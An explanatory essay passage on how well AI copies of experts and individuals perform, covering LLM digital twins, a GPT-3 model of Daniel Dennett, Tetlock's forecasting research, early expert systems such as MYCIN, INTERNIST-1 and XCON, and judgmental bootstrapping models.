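Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, studied people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, knowledge and economic preferences. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers, about 128,000 characters in all, and told it to respond as that person. Then 1,784 of the people and their copies took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

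Accuracy in this experiment was 1 minus the average gap between the person's answers and the copy's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the copy answered 6, the accuracy for that answer was 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. The correlation instead measures whether people who scored higher than others had copies that also scored higher.

| What the copy had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation |
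|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Age, education, politics and 11 other such facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| The full record | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The full record made the copies only 1.4 percentage points more accurate than a model that knew nothing about the person. It improved the correlation more, but only to 0.20, which is still low. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall, so the weakness wasn't limited to one model.

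Other published figures are more flattering. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) reports that copies made from the same records had earlier reached 71.7% accuracy, or 87.7% of the human benchmark, and that copies made from interviews and surveys had reached 86% of theirs. The benchmark is how well people reproduce their own answers when asked again, which is a sensible ceiling because nobody is perfectly consistent. But 88% of that ceiling is less impressive when random answers also score high, and on Peng and colleagues' questions they scored 0.629.

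Part of the problem may be that 500 answers contain limited information about a person. Peng and colleagues trained an ordinary statistical model on the same records plus up to 650 people's answers to each new question, and the correlation between its predictions and the remaining people's answers stayed below 0.29. Even a long record may therefore be of little use unless it includes judgements similar to the one being predicted. A model copying a cardiologist would probably learn more from a few dozen of her past decisions about chest pain than from her collected emails.

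The copies also erred by performing better than the people they copied. Two of the 19 studies had questions with objectively correct answers, including some about the fees and surcharges that shoppers face. The copies tended to show perfect knowledge on these questions, while the people didn't. The copies also failed to show the compromise effect, the tendency to choose the middle option when a more extreme one is added to the list. This happened even though each record included the person's answers to 85 questions testing cognitive abilities, which gave the model some evidence of the person's limits. Role-playing models made the same kind of mistake when they answered questions about things their characters couldn't have known.

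The default effect, in which people stick with whatever option is already selected, was an exception to the copies' greater rationality. They showed it strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues think the model was probably trained on accounts of the classic experiment and reproduced the published result. A copy may therefore pass a well-known psychological test by repeating published findings.

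Peng and colleagues suggest that such copies might be more useful as "well-informed advisors" than as replicas. That could work when a copy advises the person it was made from, because it would combine the model's knowledge with a rough idea of that person's tastes. But the model's knowledge is a poor reason to consult a copy of an expert. If the good answers come from what the model already knew, the user could get them without giving the model a role, and the expert's name would add only authority.

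### Sounding like Daniel Dennett

Survey scores don't measure whether a copy sounds like the person, which most people would notice first. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) tested this in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, using GPT-3, a model several generations older than GPT-5.4. They trained it further on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, then asked the model and Dennett the same ten philosophical questions. They collected four answers to each question from the model, without selecting the best ones. Participants then tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five.

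The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked his answer over the model's 51% of the time. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and the researchers had predicted that the experts would reach 80%. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs were right 48% of the time, and the 98 ordinary participants did little better than chance. On two questions, one about robots and one about free will, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

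The experts picked Dennett's answer from the five options 51% of the time. If they either recognised it or guessed at random, they recognised it about 39% of the time, since 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.2 = 0.51. But each question included four machine answers, any of which could have fooled them. An average machine answer attracted only about 12% of the experts' choices, so they would usually have chosen Dennett's answer over a single machine answer.

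Even a perfect score for the model would have shown only that experts couldn't tell its answers from Dennett's. Participants in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* couldn't question the model or follow up a suspicious reply, as a judge in a Turing test can. The model also didn't reliably express Dennett's views. It could produce a sentence about free will in his vocabulary and rhythm that he would have rejected, and only someone who knew his work would have much chance of noticing. The people most likely to consult a copy of Dennett rather than read him are closer to the study's ordinary participants than to its experts. Nobody scored the answers for correctness, because questions about free will have no agreed answers.

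Newer models are better at recognising how someone would reply, but they still struggle to write the reply. In *TwinVoice*, Du, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave models the past posts or messages of real people, and the background of characters in novels, and asked which of four replies each person or character had made. GPT-5 chose correctly 71.2% of the time. On a smaller set of questions that human volunteers also attempted, it got 60% right, compared with 66% for the volunteers' majority vote. When GPT-5 had to write the replies itself and then grade them, it rated their similarity to the real ones at an average of only 2.13 on a scale from 1 to 5. Recalling facts from the person's history was one of the models' weakest skills.

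### Whom to copy

Dennett suited the experiment because he had published so much. Anyone who gives a model only a name also needs someone who has published a lot, which favours famous experts. A company that uses experts' names to sell a product, as Grammarly did with its AI writing feedback, has a further reason to choose famous ones. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades studying whether famous experts have better judgement than obscure ones.

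Tetlock asked about 280 people whose work involved forecasting, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, to predict events such as elections, wars and changes in inflation. He and the journalist Dan Gardner report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. A doctorate, a professorship or even a Nobel Prize added almost nothing beyond what an attentive newspaper reader would know.

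Tetlock, quoted in Menand's *Everybody's an Expert*, wrote that experts in demand were "more overconfident" than their colleagues out of the limelight. That needn't mean that they guessed wrong more often. CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) makes the broader claim that "the more famous the experts, the worse they performed."

Overconfidence alone can still worsen a forecaster's score. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), Tetlock says that the very best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of victory, while the most overconfident went as high as 95% or 98%. All of them favoured Clinton, who lost, but a 98% forecast had a Brier score of 0.98² = 0.96, almost twice as bad as the 0.7² = 0.49 for a 70% forecast.

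Gardner and Tetlock attribute most of the difference between good and bad forecasters to their style of thinking, so fame probably doesn't ruin anyone's judgement by itself. The worse forecasters, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs, applied one big idea to everything and were quick to call things certain or impossible, while the better ones, the foxes, drew on many sources and often said "maybe". Television producers prefer hedgehogs as guests, and Tetlock describes experts, media and audience as caught in a "symbiotic triangle" in which each rewards the others for confident predictions.

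This may not apply to every expert. The economist Bryan Caplan objects in *Tackling Tetlock* that Tetlock chose hard and disputed questions, which even good experts would often get wrong. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, stresses that the experts still beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. A famous heart surgeon may also have become famous by keeping patients alive, which is a better sign of skill than an ability to talk well on air.

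Fame is a poor basis for choosing whom a model should copy on political and economic questions. The pundit who appears most in a model's training data is likely to be one whom the media rewarded for sounding certain. A faithful copy would sound just as certain, while a less faithful one might combine that certainty with the model's ordinary knowledge, making it more confident than the baseline but no more accurate.

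Gardner and Tetlock say that weather forecasters and professional bridge players are among the best-calibrated groups researchers have studied, because both make explicit predictions and soon learn whether they were right. A user who wants a copy with good judgement would do well to choose someone with a record of such predictions and their results. Few such people are famous, so a model would need to be given that record to copy them.

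## What expert systems captured of experts' knowledge and what they missed

An expert system applies rules or facts drawn from human experts to reach conclusions in a narrow field, such as choosing antibiotics. From the 1970s to the 1990s, builders of these systems started with a program that could do nothing in the field and added experts' knowledge piece by piece. By contrast, a prompt that calls a language model a cardiologist contains no knowledge of cardiology. According to LIMSWiki's *Expert system*, Edward Feigenbaum, who led the Stanford project behind several early expert systems, held that such a program gets its power from the knowledge in it rather than from its particular method of reasoning. If he was right, a system's judgement could only be as good as the knowledge its builders managed to extract.

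### From an expert's answers to rules

Extracting experts' knowledge became a job in its own right, which Feigenbaum called knowledge engineering. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes knowledge engineers as people who help experts formulate what they know and put it in a form a program can use. The engineer interviewed the expert, wrote the answers as if-then rules, and ran them through an inference program, which works out which rules apply to a case. The expert then looked at the results on test cases, the two discussed the mistakes, and the engineer changed the rules.

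MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, recommended drugs for infections of the blood and later for meningitis. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter from the project's history, MYCIN's experts rarely spoke with certainty and used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". The developers therefore attached a certainty factor to most conclusions, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

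One of MYCIN's rules suggested treating burned patients for *Pseudomonas*, an aggressive bacterium that resists most common antibiotics. With an invented certainty factor, it would look like this:

IF the patient has a serious burn, THEN there is evidence (0.6) that *Pseudomonas* is causing the infection.

Another rule added support for *Pseudomonas* if the patient also had a particular kind of skin sore. Suppose that rule's factor is 0.5. When two rules support the same conclusion, MYCIN combines their factors, X and Y, like this:

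X + Y × (1 − X) = 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8

Each rule removes a share of the remaining doubt, and the order of the rules makes no difference. The burn rule removes 60% of the doubt, and the sore rule removes half of the 40% that is left. A doctor who was unsure about a finding could answer "Yes (0.7)", and MYCIN would then reduce the rule's contribution. For the burn rule, it would fall from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

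### Why 0.8 does not mean 80%

A certainty factor of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% probability, because it measures how much the evidence reduces doubt and leaves out the starting probability. A factor of 0.6, which removes 60% of the doubt, raises a probability of 10% to 64% and a probability of 50% to 80%. The developers argued that this hardly mattered for identifying organisms, because with so many candidates each one starts out improbable. But they also used certainty factors for yes-or-no questions, where one of the two answers must start at 50% or more.

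The formula also ignores whether two findings overlap. Suppose the probability of *Pseudomonas* starts at 10%, and the burn alone would raise it to 64% and the sore alone to 55%. If the two are independent signs, the probability with both should be about 95%. If they are two signs of the same thing, it should stay at 64%. MYCIN's formula gives 82% either way. Ten rules with a factor of only 0.3 each would combine to 0.97, even if all ten reflected the same fact.

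Some certainty factors represented more than probability. The experts gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight because it often kills, so its certainty factor partly reflected the danger of missing it. The triage results for emergency roles were hard to interpret because they mixed evidence and threshold in the same way. A low factor could also mean either that a finding raised the probability slightly or that the expert wasn't sure the rule was sound.

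The developers knew about most of these problems by 1976, and one of them, Edward Shortliffe, proposed five alternatives. They kept certainty factors partly because MYCIN was already making excellent decisions. Its task was forgiving, since it had to find drugs that covered a group of likely organisms, not identify the most likely one. A program can evidently make good decisions even when its stated confidence means very little.

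They weren't aiming for fidelity to anyone's reasoning either. When the philosopher Patrick Suppes asked whether they were modelling how physicians think or how physicians ought to think, they said neither. They wanted a program that made decisions comparable to experts' and that physicians could follow.

### MYCIN and nine human prescribers

An early evaluation of MYCIN on blood infections was encouraging but hard to interpret, partly because the specialists judging the advice knew which of it came from the program. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) removed that problem in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. Five Stanford specialists in infectious diseases, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each read the same written summaries and prescribed treatment, as did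 MYCIN. The treatments the patients had actually received made up a tenth set of prescriptions.

Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions. The researchers put the prescriptions in random order and a standard format, and didn't tell the specialists that one prescriber was a computer. The program's reputation and way of writing therefore couldn't affect its ratings.

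| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (out of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treating physicians | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Stanford specialists (average of five) | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

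MYCIN received 52 acceptable ratings, and the best-rated Stanford specialist received 50. That difference is too small to show that MYCIN was better, given only ten cases, but the ratings do place it among the specialists and well above the student.

The judges also disagreed a good deal among themselves. For one patient, MYCIN and four of the judges prescribed penicillin. The other four would have added a second drug until the laboratory identified the organism, and marked penicillin alone as unacceptable. And in all ten cases, MYCIN's treatment covered the infection that doctors eventually identified, so its score of 65% doesn't mean that a third of its prescriptions would have failed.

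The treating physicians also covered every infection, but often by prescribing more drugs. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN was more selective, which is better evidence of skill than coverage alone.

Yu and colleagues credit the result largely to MYCIN's knowledge of meningitis, which was more comprehensive than most physicians'. It came from specialists, published case series, hundreds of patient records and recent journals. In one case the recommended drug combination had appeared only in recent issues of specialist journals. The program also always took account of the rare diseases in its rules, and of the fact that a week of headaches before admission can point to tuberculosis.

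### INTERNIST-1 and Jack Myers

MYCIN covered a small part of medicine. At the University of Pittsburgh, the computer scientist Harry Pople and the physician Jack Myers tried to cover all of internal medicine. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, Myers recalls that Pople's first programs sought "to emulate my diagnostic process".

The nickname exaggerates a little, because the disease profiles also drew on the medical literature and on other expert clinicians, as Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) explain in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*. Myers and his student assistants worked through the major diseases one at a time, listing the findings that can occur in each. They used short scales to rate how strongly each finding should suggest the disease and how often patients with the disease have it. They also rated how important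 it was to explain each finding, regardless of the disease.

INTERNIST-1 turned these judgements into points. For alcoholic hepatitis, a history of alcoholism was worth 10 points, jaundice 4, and a characteristic protein deposit in a liver biopsy 20. If the patient had all three but still had their appetite, which most patients with the disease lose, the program took off 15, leaving 19. It took off more for any finding that the disease couldn't explain. It then grouped diseases that would explain the same findings, and chose the highest-scoring one if it was at least 90 points ahead of the next.

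Miller and colleagues evaluated the program on published cases from Massachusetts General Hospital, from a year whose cases they had not used to develop it. These were difficult cases that an invited expert, the discussant, had worked through at a conference before hearing the pathologist's findings. Nineteen cases qualified, with 43 major diagnoses between them.

| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Discussants |
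|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses (out of 43) | 25 | 28 | 35 |
| Diagnoses of diseases the patients did not have | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| Definite diagnoses that were right | 17 of 22 (77%) | 23 of 31 (74%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| Tentative diagnoses that were right | 8 of 14 (57%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |

The program found almost as many of the diseases as the hospital's clinicians but far fewer than the discussants. It made fewer definite diagnoses than either group, and those it made were right about as often as theirs. The numbers are small, but INTERNIST-1 seems to have been reasonably good at distinguishing when a definite diagnosis was warranted, at least among the diseases in its knowledge base.

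That last condition ruled out 23 of the 42 cases the researchers had looked at, because at least one major diagnosis was missing from the program. They estimated that INTERNIST-1 covered 70% to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If a typical patient has three, the chance that all of them are covered is at most 0.75³, or 42%. Excluding those cases was a fair way to test the program's reasoning, but a hospital also has to diagnose patients whose diseases the program doesn't cover.

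The method of choosing a diagnosis made this worse. INTERNIST-1 required a disease to be well ahead of its rivals, but didn't require it to fit the patient well. If the true disease was missing from the program, a poor match could win, and a leading disease with no rivals won automatically. The program could leave a diagnosis undecided when the leading diseases were close, but it had no test for whether a case was outside its knowledge. Because the evaluation left such cases out, it doesn't show how often the program would have settled on a wrong diagnosis in them.

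Myers wasn't a contestant in the evaluation, so it doesn't show how closely INTERNIST-1 reproduced his judgement. But some of the program's mistakes clearly weren't his. It couldn't represent time and could represent little of anatomy. In one case it couldn't determine whether the pancreas or the liver was pressing on the patient's stomach, and it diagnosed liver cancer instead of pancreatitis. It also counted bilirubin in the blood and bilirubin in the urine as separate evidence, although the first usually leads to the second. Any physician could have explained these things to Pople, but the format of the disease profiles had no place for them.

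Miller and colleagues concluded that INTERNIST-1 wasn't reliable enough for clinical use. Twelve years later, in *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, Berner and colleagues (1994) tested its successor, QMR, and three other commercial programs on 105 difficult cases based on real patients. For comparison, ten expert clinicians drew up lists of reasonable diagnoses. The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52% to 71% across the programs, but only 19% to 37% of the suggestions were relevant. On average, the programs suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses on the experts' lists.

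The programs also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts considered relevant but hadn't thought of. Those would be useful to a physician who could tell them from the irrelevant ones, and Berner and colleagues recommended the programs only for such physicians. A patient reading the same list would have had no good way to choose, so the programs could add to an expert's judgement but not replace it.

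### What the experts at Digital forgot to mention

The best-documented account of getting knowledge out of experts comes from outside medicine. Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose the parts of their computers from hundreds of components, so most orders were unique, and some lacked essential parts or combined parts that didn't work together. Skilled employees checked each order and worked out where everything went. Digital had tried and failed several times to automate this with ordinary software. In *The Formative Years*, McDermott (1981) describes building an expert system for the task at Carnegie Mellon University. He called it R1, and Digital called it XCON.

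McDermott learned the basics from an engineer at Digital and two manuals, and within about three months of work he had a prototype of R1 with 250 rules that could handle simple orders. He guessed that it contained about half the knowledge it needed. Over the next five months he showed its output to experts, who pointed out mistakes, and each discussion usually produced several new rules. R1 ended up with about 750 rules, so the special cases had taken about twice as many as the basic task.

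The experts couldn't reliably tell what they had left out. They swore that they had told McDermott everything relevant to two parts of the job, so he wrote those parts as fixed procedures instead of rules, but they were wrong. He concluded that experts could apparently supply the knowledge only as they saw from the program's mistakes what was missing.

In late 1979, six experts checked R1's work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes. Ten were in fine details that the human configurers didn't normally work out. Digital put the program into use and expected it to get at least 90% of orders right soon. Instead, between May and December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders.

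The true error rate was lower, because about a fifth of the reported problems were not real and another fifth came from mistakes in the orders as entered. If each report concerned one problem with one order, R1's rules or its parts database were at fault in about 24% of orders, roughly the same rate as 12 mistakes in 50. R1 may have improved even so, because the orders had become more complicated. McDermott's explanation is that R1 was still very inexperienced and had processed only a tiny fraction of possible orders.

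One complaint that summer was about a feature that worked as intended. R1 added missing parts to incomplete orders, which was one of the main reasons for building it. But factory staff assembled what they could and contacted the customer about the rest, so R1's plans for these orders, about 20% of the total, were useless to them. Apparently nobody had thought to tell McDermott about this practice, and it was unlikely to come up in interviews about how parts fit together.

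### The bottleneck and what experts cannot say

Feigenbaum called acquiring knowledge the bottleneck in building expert systems. How long this took depended on the field. INTERNIST-1's profiles of just over 500 diseases took 15 person-years, or about a week and a half of work each, and still left out more than a quarter of the major diagnoses. R1 was ready for regular use after less than one person-year. Its field was much smaller, and its experts could usually say definitely whether a configuration was right, because engineers had designed the parts.

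Some expertise may be impossible to put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and called such knowledge tacit. For example, we can recognise a face among thousands without being able to say how. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, applied a similar idea to expert systems in their 1986 book *Mind over Machine*. They argued that beginners follow rules, but experts recognise what to do from long experience. In their view, an expert who is pressed for rules falls back on the ones beginners learn, so a program built from those rules should perform worse than the expert.

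The knowledge missing from R1 and INTERNIST-1 could be put into words, so their failures give the Dreyfus brothers less support than one might expect. The experts at Digital could state what R1 lacked once a mistake reminded them of it, so they had forgotten it or taken it for granted. Myers could surely have said that one symptom came before another, but his program had no way to record it. MYCIN is even harder for the Dreyfus brothers to explain, because a program made of explicit rules got higher ratings than all five Stanford specialists.

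But the MYCIN comparison may have left out the part of the job where tacit skill matters most. All the prescribers worked from the same written summary, so somebody had already examined the patient, noticed signs such as a rash and decided what to record. The test therefore couldn't detect any advantage a specialist has in recognizing on sight that something is wrong with a patient. INTERNIST-1 depended even more on a human observer, because users had to describe each patient in its own vocabulary of about 3,550 findings. These programs captured much of how experts reason from a description of a case, but very little of how they produce that description.

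A statistician can also model an expert's judgement by fitting a formula to the expert's decisions, instead of interviewing the expert for rules.

### Upkeep and abandonment

Knowledge also goes out of date. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, considered direct, exploratory programming suitable for small knowledge bases that seldom need changing. XCON's was large and changed often, because Digital kept introducing new components and extending the program to more of its computers. Polit (1984), in *R1 And Beyond*, reports that it had grown to 2,500 rules. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, put the total at 6,200, with about half of them changing every year, or about 12 every working day.

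Changing one rule can alter when others apply, so a longer list is harder to edit safely. McDermott's team rewrote R1 in 1980, cutting it from 750 rules to about 500 by removing duplication and finding simpler generalisations. By 1987, Soloway and colleagues considered XCON's performance satisfactory but the system increasingly difficult to change, and Digital was rewriting it in a new language designed for easier maintenance. MYCIN's developers similarly struggled to find which rules had caused a mistake. According to *Advanced Information Systems*, they added a second program, TEIRESIAS, to explain MYCIN's decisions and help clinicians correct its rules.

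Solving these technical problems takes staff. Polit, who worked at Digital, thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Most of the engineers who took over XCON had no experience of AI, and none knew the language it was written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain it themselves. Digital later set up a training course of 14 weeks in the classroom followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

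Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, telephoned companies to find out what had become of the commercial expert systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third were still thriving. The most important causes of the systems' short lives seemed to be managerial: users didn't accept the system, its developers left, nobody managed the move from development to maintenance, or the company's priorities changed. Gill found that many systems' short lives did not come from failing to meet their technical or economic goals.

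The survey therefore isn't good evidence that expert systems gave bad advice. It is also limited as evidence that they gave good advice, because a system can meet its sponsor's targets without matching an expert, and a catalogue of commercial applications leaves out projects that failed early. Technical and managerial causes are also harder to separate than the survey's categories suggest. When a developer leaves and nobody else can understand the program's 2,000 rules, the company has a staffing problem, but the way the program stores knowledge has made it much worse.

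### Rules from an expert and the name of a profession

Without its rules, MYCIN couldn't have recommended a single drug, whereas a language model answers medical questions with or without "You are an emergency physician" in the prompt. An expert role gives the model a job title, but nothing like the hundreds of facts McDermott's experts supplied about which parts fit together.

The closer modern equivalent of an expert system is a prompt that includes a treatment guideline, a hospital's own procedures or a person's past decisions. Such information made a large difference in the experiments with economic forecasters and finance chiefs, while a name and a biography made little. But as with expert systems, someone has to collect the information, keep it current and notice what the experts left out.

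The comparison fails because a language model has already learned from textbooks, journal articles, case reports and arguments between specialists, far more than Myers and his students could have typed in. A role might direct the model to some of that knowledge, but telling MYCIN that it was a cardiologist would have had no such effect. The model can also learn a pattern from thousands of written cases even if no expert has put it into words, so it may avoid part of the bottleneck. Unlike INTERNIST-1, it can take a description of a patient in ordinary language, including the order of events.

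The text that language models learn from still leaves out some of what experts know. An experienced nurse's sense that a patient is about to deteriorate is in the training data only if someone has written about it, and a factory's habit of telephoning the customer may never have been written down.

An expert system's limits were at least easy to inspect. Before testing INTERNIST-1, Miller and colleagues could check whether a disease was on the program's list, and they knew that it could not diagnose one that wasn't. A language model has no such list, and it can produce a fluent answer about a disease that barely appeared in its training data.

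## When a copy of an expert judges better than the expert

The experts at Digital could configure a computer even though they couldn't list everything they knew about doing it. A researcher can avoid that problem by ignoring how experts describe their methods and using only their decisions to build a model of a judge, a formula that predicts one person's verdicts from the information that person saw. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) calls this a type of expert system in which the researcher infers the rules from the expert's forecasts. These formulas are the strongest evidence that emulating an expert can improve judgement, since they have often been more accurate than the people they copied.

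### Fitting a formula to verdicts

Suppose a cardiologist rates how urgently 200 patients need tests, from 0 to 10, using only a form that lists their age, their blood pressure, whether their chest tightens with effort, and so on. A researcher records these entries, called cues, along with her ratings. A linear regression then finds the weights that best reproduce the ratings:

predicted rating = b₀ + b₁ × (cue 1) + b₂ × (cue 2) + …

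This step does not use the patients' true diagnoses. The researcher needs them only afterwards, to score both the cardiologist and the formula, preferably on new patients.

The formula can be more accurate than the expert, even though everything in it came from her ratings, because it is more consistent. She might give two identical forms a 6 on Monday and an 8 on Friday, when she is tired, while the formula gives both a 7. If the difference between her two ratings had nothing to do with the patients, removing it can only make the ratings more accurate.

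*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) tested this on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated how likely 861 psychiatric patients were to be psychotic rather than neurotic, using the patients' scores on the 11 scales of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. The task seemed poorly suited to a simple formula, because clinicians believed that the pattern of the scores mattered, and a weighted sum can't represent a pattern.

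Goldberg measured accuracy as the correlation between the ratings and the patients' actual diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The average clinician scored 0.28 and the average formula 0.31. Twenty-five of the 29 formulas beat the clinician they were based on, and no clinician beat their formula by much. Most formulas also beat their clinicians on new patients: 79% did when built from 123 patients and tested on the other 738, and 72% did when built from only 86.

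An improvement of 0.03 is small, and Goldberg found better options. Averaging all 29 clinicians' ratings scored 0.35, and a simple formula based on patients' true diagnoses scored 0.44. When good records of outcomes exist, it is therefore better to build a model from those than from an expert's judgements. Goldberg recommended modelling the judge when such records are missing. His example was a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre, who seldom learns what happened to callers.

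### When the formula wins and when it loses

Goldberg explained his results with the lens model equation, which psychologists had developed in the 1960s:

r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

- **r** is the expert's accuracy, the correlation between the expert's judgements and the truth.
- **G** is how well the expert weights the cues. It is the correlation between the predictions of two formulas, one fitted to the expert's judgements and the other to the truth.
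- **Re** is how well the formula fitted to the truth predicts it. It is low when the cues say little about the outcome.
- **Rs** is how well the formula fitted to the expert's judgements predicts them. It is low if the expert is inconsistent, or uses information that the formula leaves out.
- **C** is the correlation between the errors of those two formulas. It is positive if the expert tends to depart from the formula in the right direction.

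A formula that replaces the expert applies its weights perfectly, so Rs is 1, the second half of the equation disappears, and the formula's accuracy is G × Re.

Suppose G is 0.9 and both Re and Rs are 0.7. If C is 0, the expert's departures from the formula are noise. The expert scores 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.44, and the formula scores 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

Now suppose C is 0.4, perhaps because the cardiologist notices that a patient looks grey, which isn't on the form. The second half of the equation adds 0.4 × 0.714 × 0.714 = 0.204, so she scores about 0.645 and narrowly beats the formula. They tie when C is about 0.37.

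The formula copies her equally well in both cases, with ratings that correlate 0.7 with hers, but its ratings are more accurate than hers only in the first.

For the average clinician in Goldberg's study, G was 0.68, Re 0.46, Rs 0.77 and C 0.08. The formula gained about 0.07 from perfect consistency but lost about 0.05 of valid judgement that a weighted sum couldn't express. Averaging the 29 clinicians' ratings had already removed most of their inconsistency, raising Rs to 0.89. A formula fitted to the averaged ratings therefore lost more than it gained, scoring 0.33 against 0.35 for the ratings themselves.

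### Whether it matters whose weights they are

If a formula outperforms an expert because it applies the expert's policy consistently, that policy should be better than one chosen at random. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes how Dawes and his colleague Corrigan tested this. For each of five tasks, they drew 10,000 sets of random weights, fixing only the direction of each cue so that, for example, a higher test score always counted in an applicant's favour. They also tried weighting every cue equally.

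| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's clinicians) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades (80 Illinois students as judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades (41 Oregon students as judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty's later ratings of graduate students (Oregon admissions committee) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
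| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The models beat the judges every time, but random weights did about as well or better in every task except the ellipses, and equal weights beat the models in all five. In most of these tasks, the advantage came from applying a consistent formula to sensible cues, and the expert's weights added little or nothing.

The admissions result comes from Dawes's 1971 study. The cues were applicants' scores on a standard entrance exam, their undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their college. The faculty later rated 111 of the students who got in, but the committee's own ratings were comparable for only 23 of them. With so few students, a correlation of 0.19 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.56, so this row is weak evidence about the committee, though the figure for equal weights is more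 secure.

Dawes thought experts were good at choosing and recording the right information but bad at combining it. He and Corrigan wrote that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to ..." In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw and rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but the features they had recorded did predict survival when combined in a regression.

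He knew of one published exception. Libby asked 43 loan officers which of 60 companies would go bankrupt, and they were right 74% of the time on average, against 72% for the models that copied them. Many of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions, and after Goldberg adjusted the ratios, 72% of the models beat the officers they copied. So a formula can lose to an expert merely because its inputs are in an unsuitable form. Predictions from the ratio of assets to liabilities alone were right 80% of the time, which was better than the average for either the officers or their models.

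### Experts have less to gain

Modelling a judge often improves judgements, but usually only modestly. Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, argued that it should improve them slightly under almost any realistic conditions, so people could use it even when they have no outcomes to check the model against.

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combines results from 259 tasks in 78 papers, with nearly 320,000 judgements. (The published version, from 2008, covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.) The judges' average accuracy was 0.55, and the estimate for models of the judges was 0.64. That estimate may be a little high, because the researchers calculated it from G and Re and didn't test the models on new cases.

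The average combines very different results for novices and experts. Replacing novices with their models raised accuracy by 0.11, but replacing experts with theirs raised it by only 0.01. The experts' average C was 0.17, compared with 0.03 for the novices, which suggests that the experts were using valid information that the formulas left out.

Only 27 of the tasks involved experts, and those tasks also differed in other ways. In many laboratory tasks, the experimenters had calculated the right answer from the cues, so a clever judge had nothing else to notice. But after Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for several such differences, the models' advantage was still smaller for more expert judges. It was also smaller when judges had to work out the cues for themselves, as a doctor does when examining a patient, instead of reading them off a sheet.

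Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) also found in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* that models beat human judges, especially when researchers could check the answers objectively. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that studies underestimate the models' success if they don't correct for measurement error.

### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

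A language model learns from many writers, so training one is more like copying a crowd than copying one cardiologist. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used chess to test whether such a copy can beat everyone in the crowd. They trained three small models to predict the next character in records of human games from the website Lichess. One was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and the third up to 1500. None of the models was given the rules or the players' ratings. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its difficulty levels.

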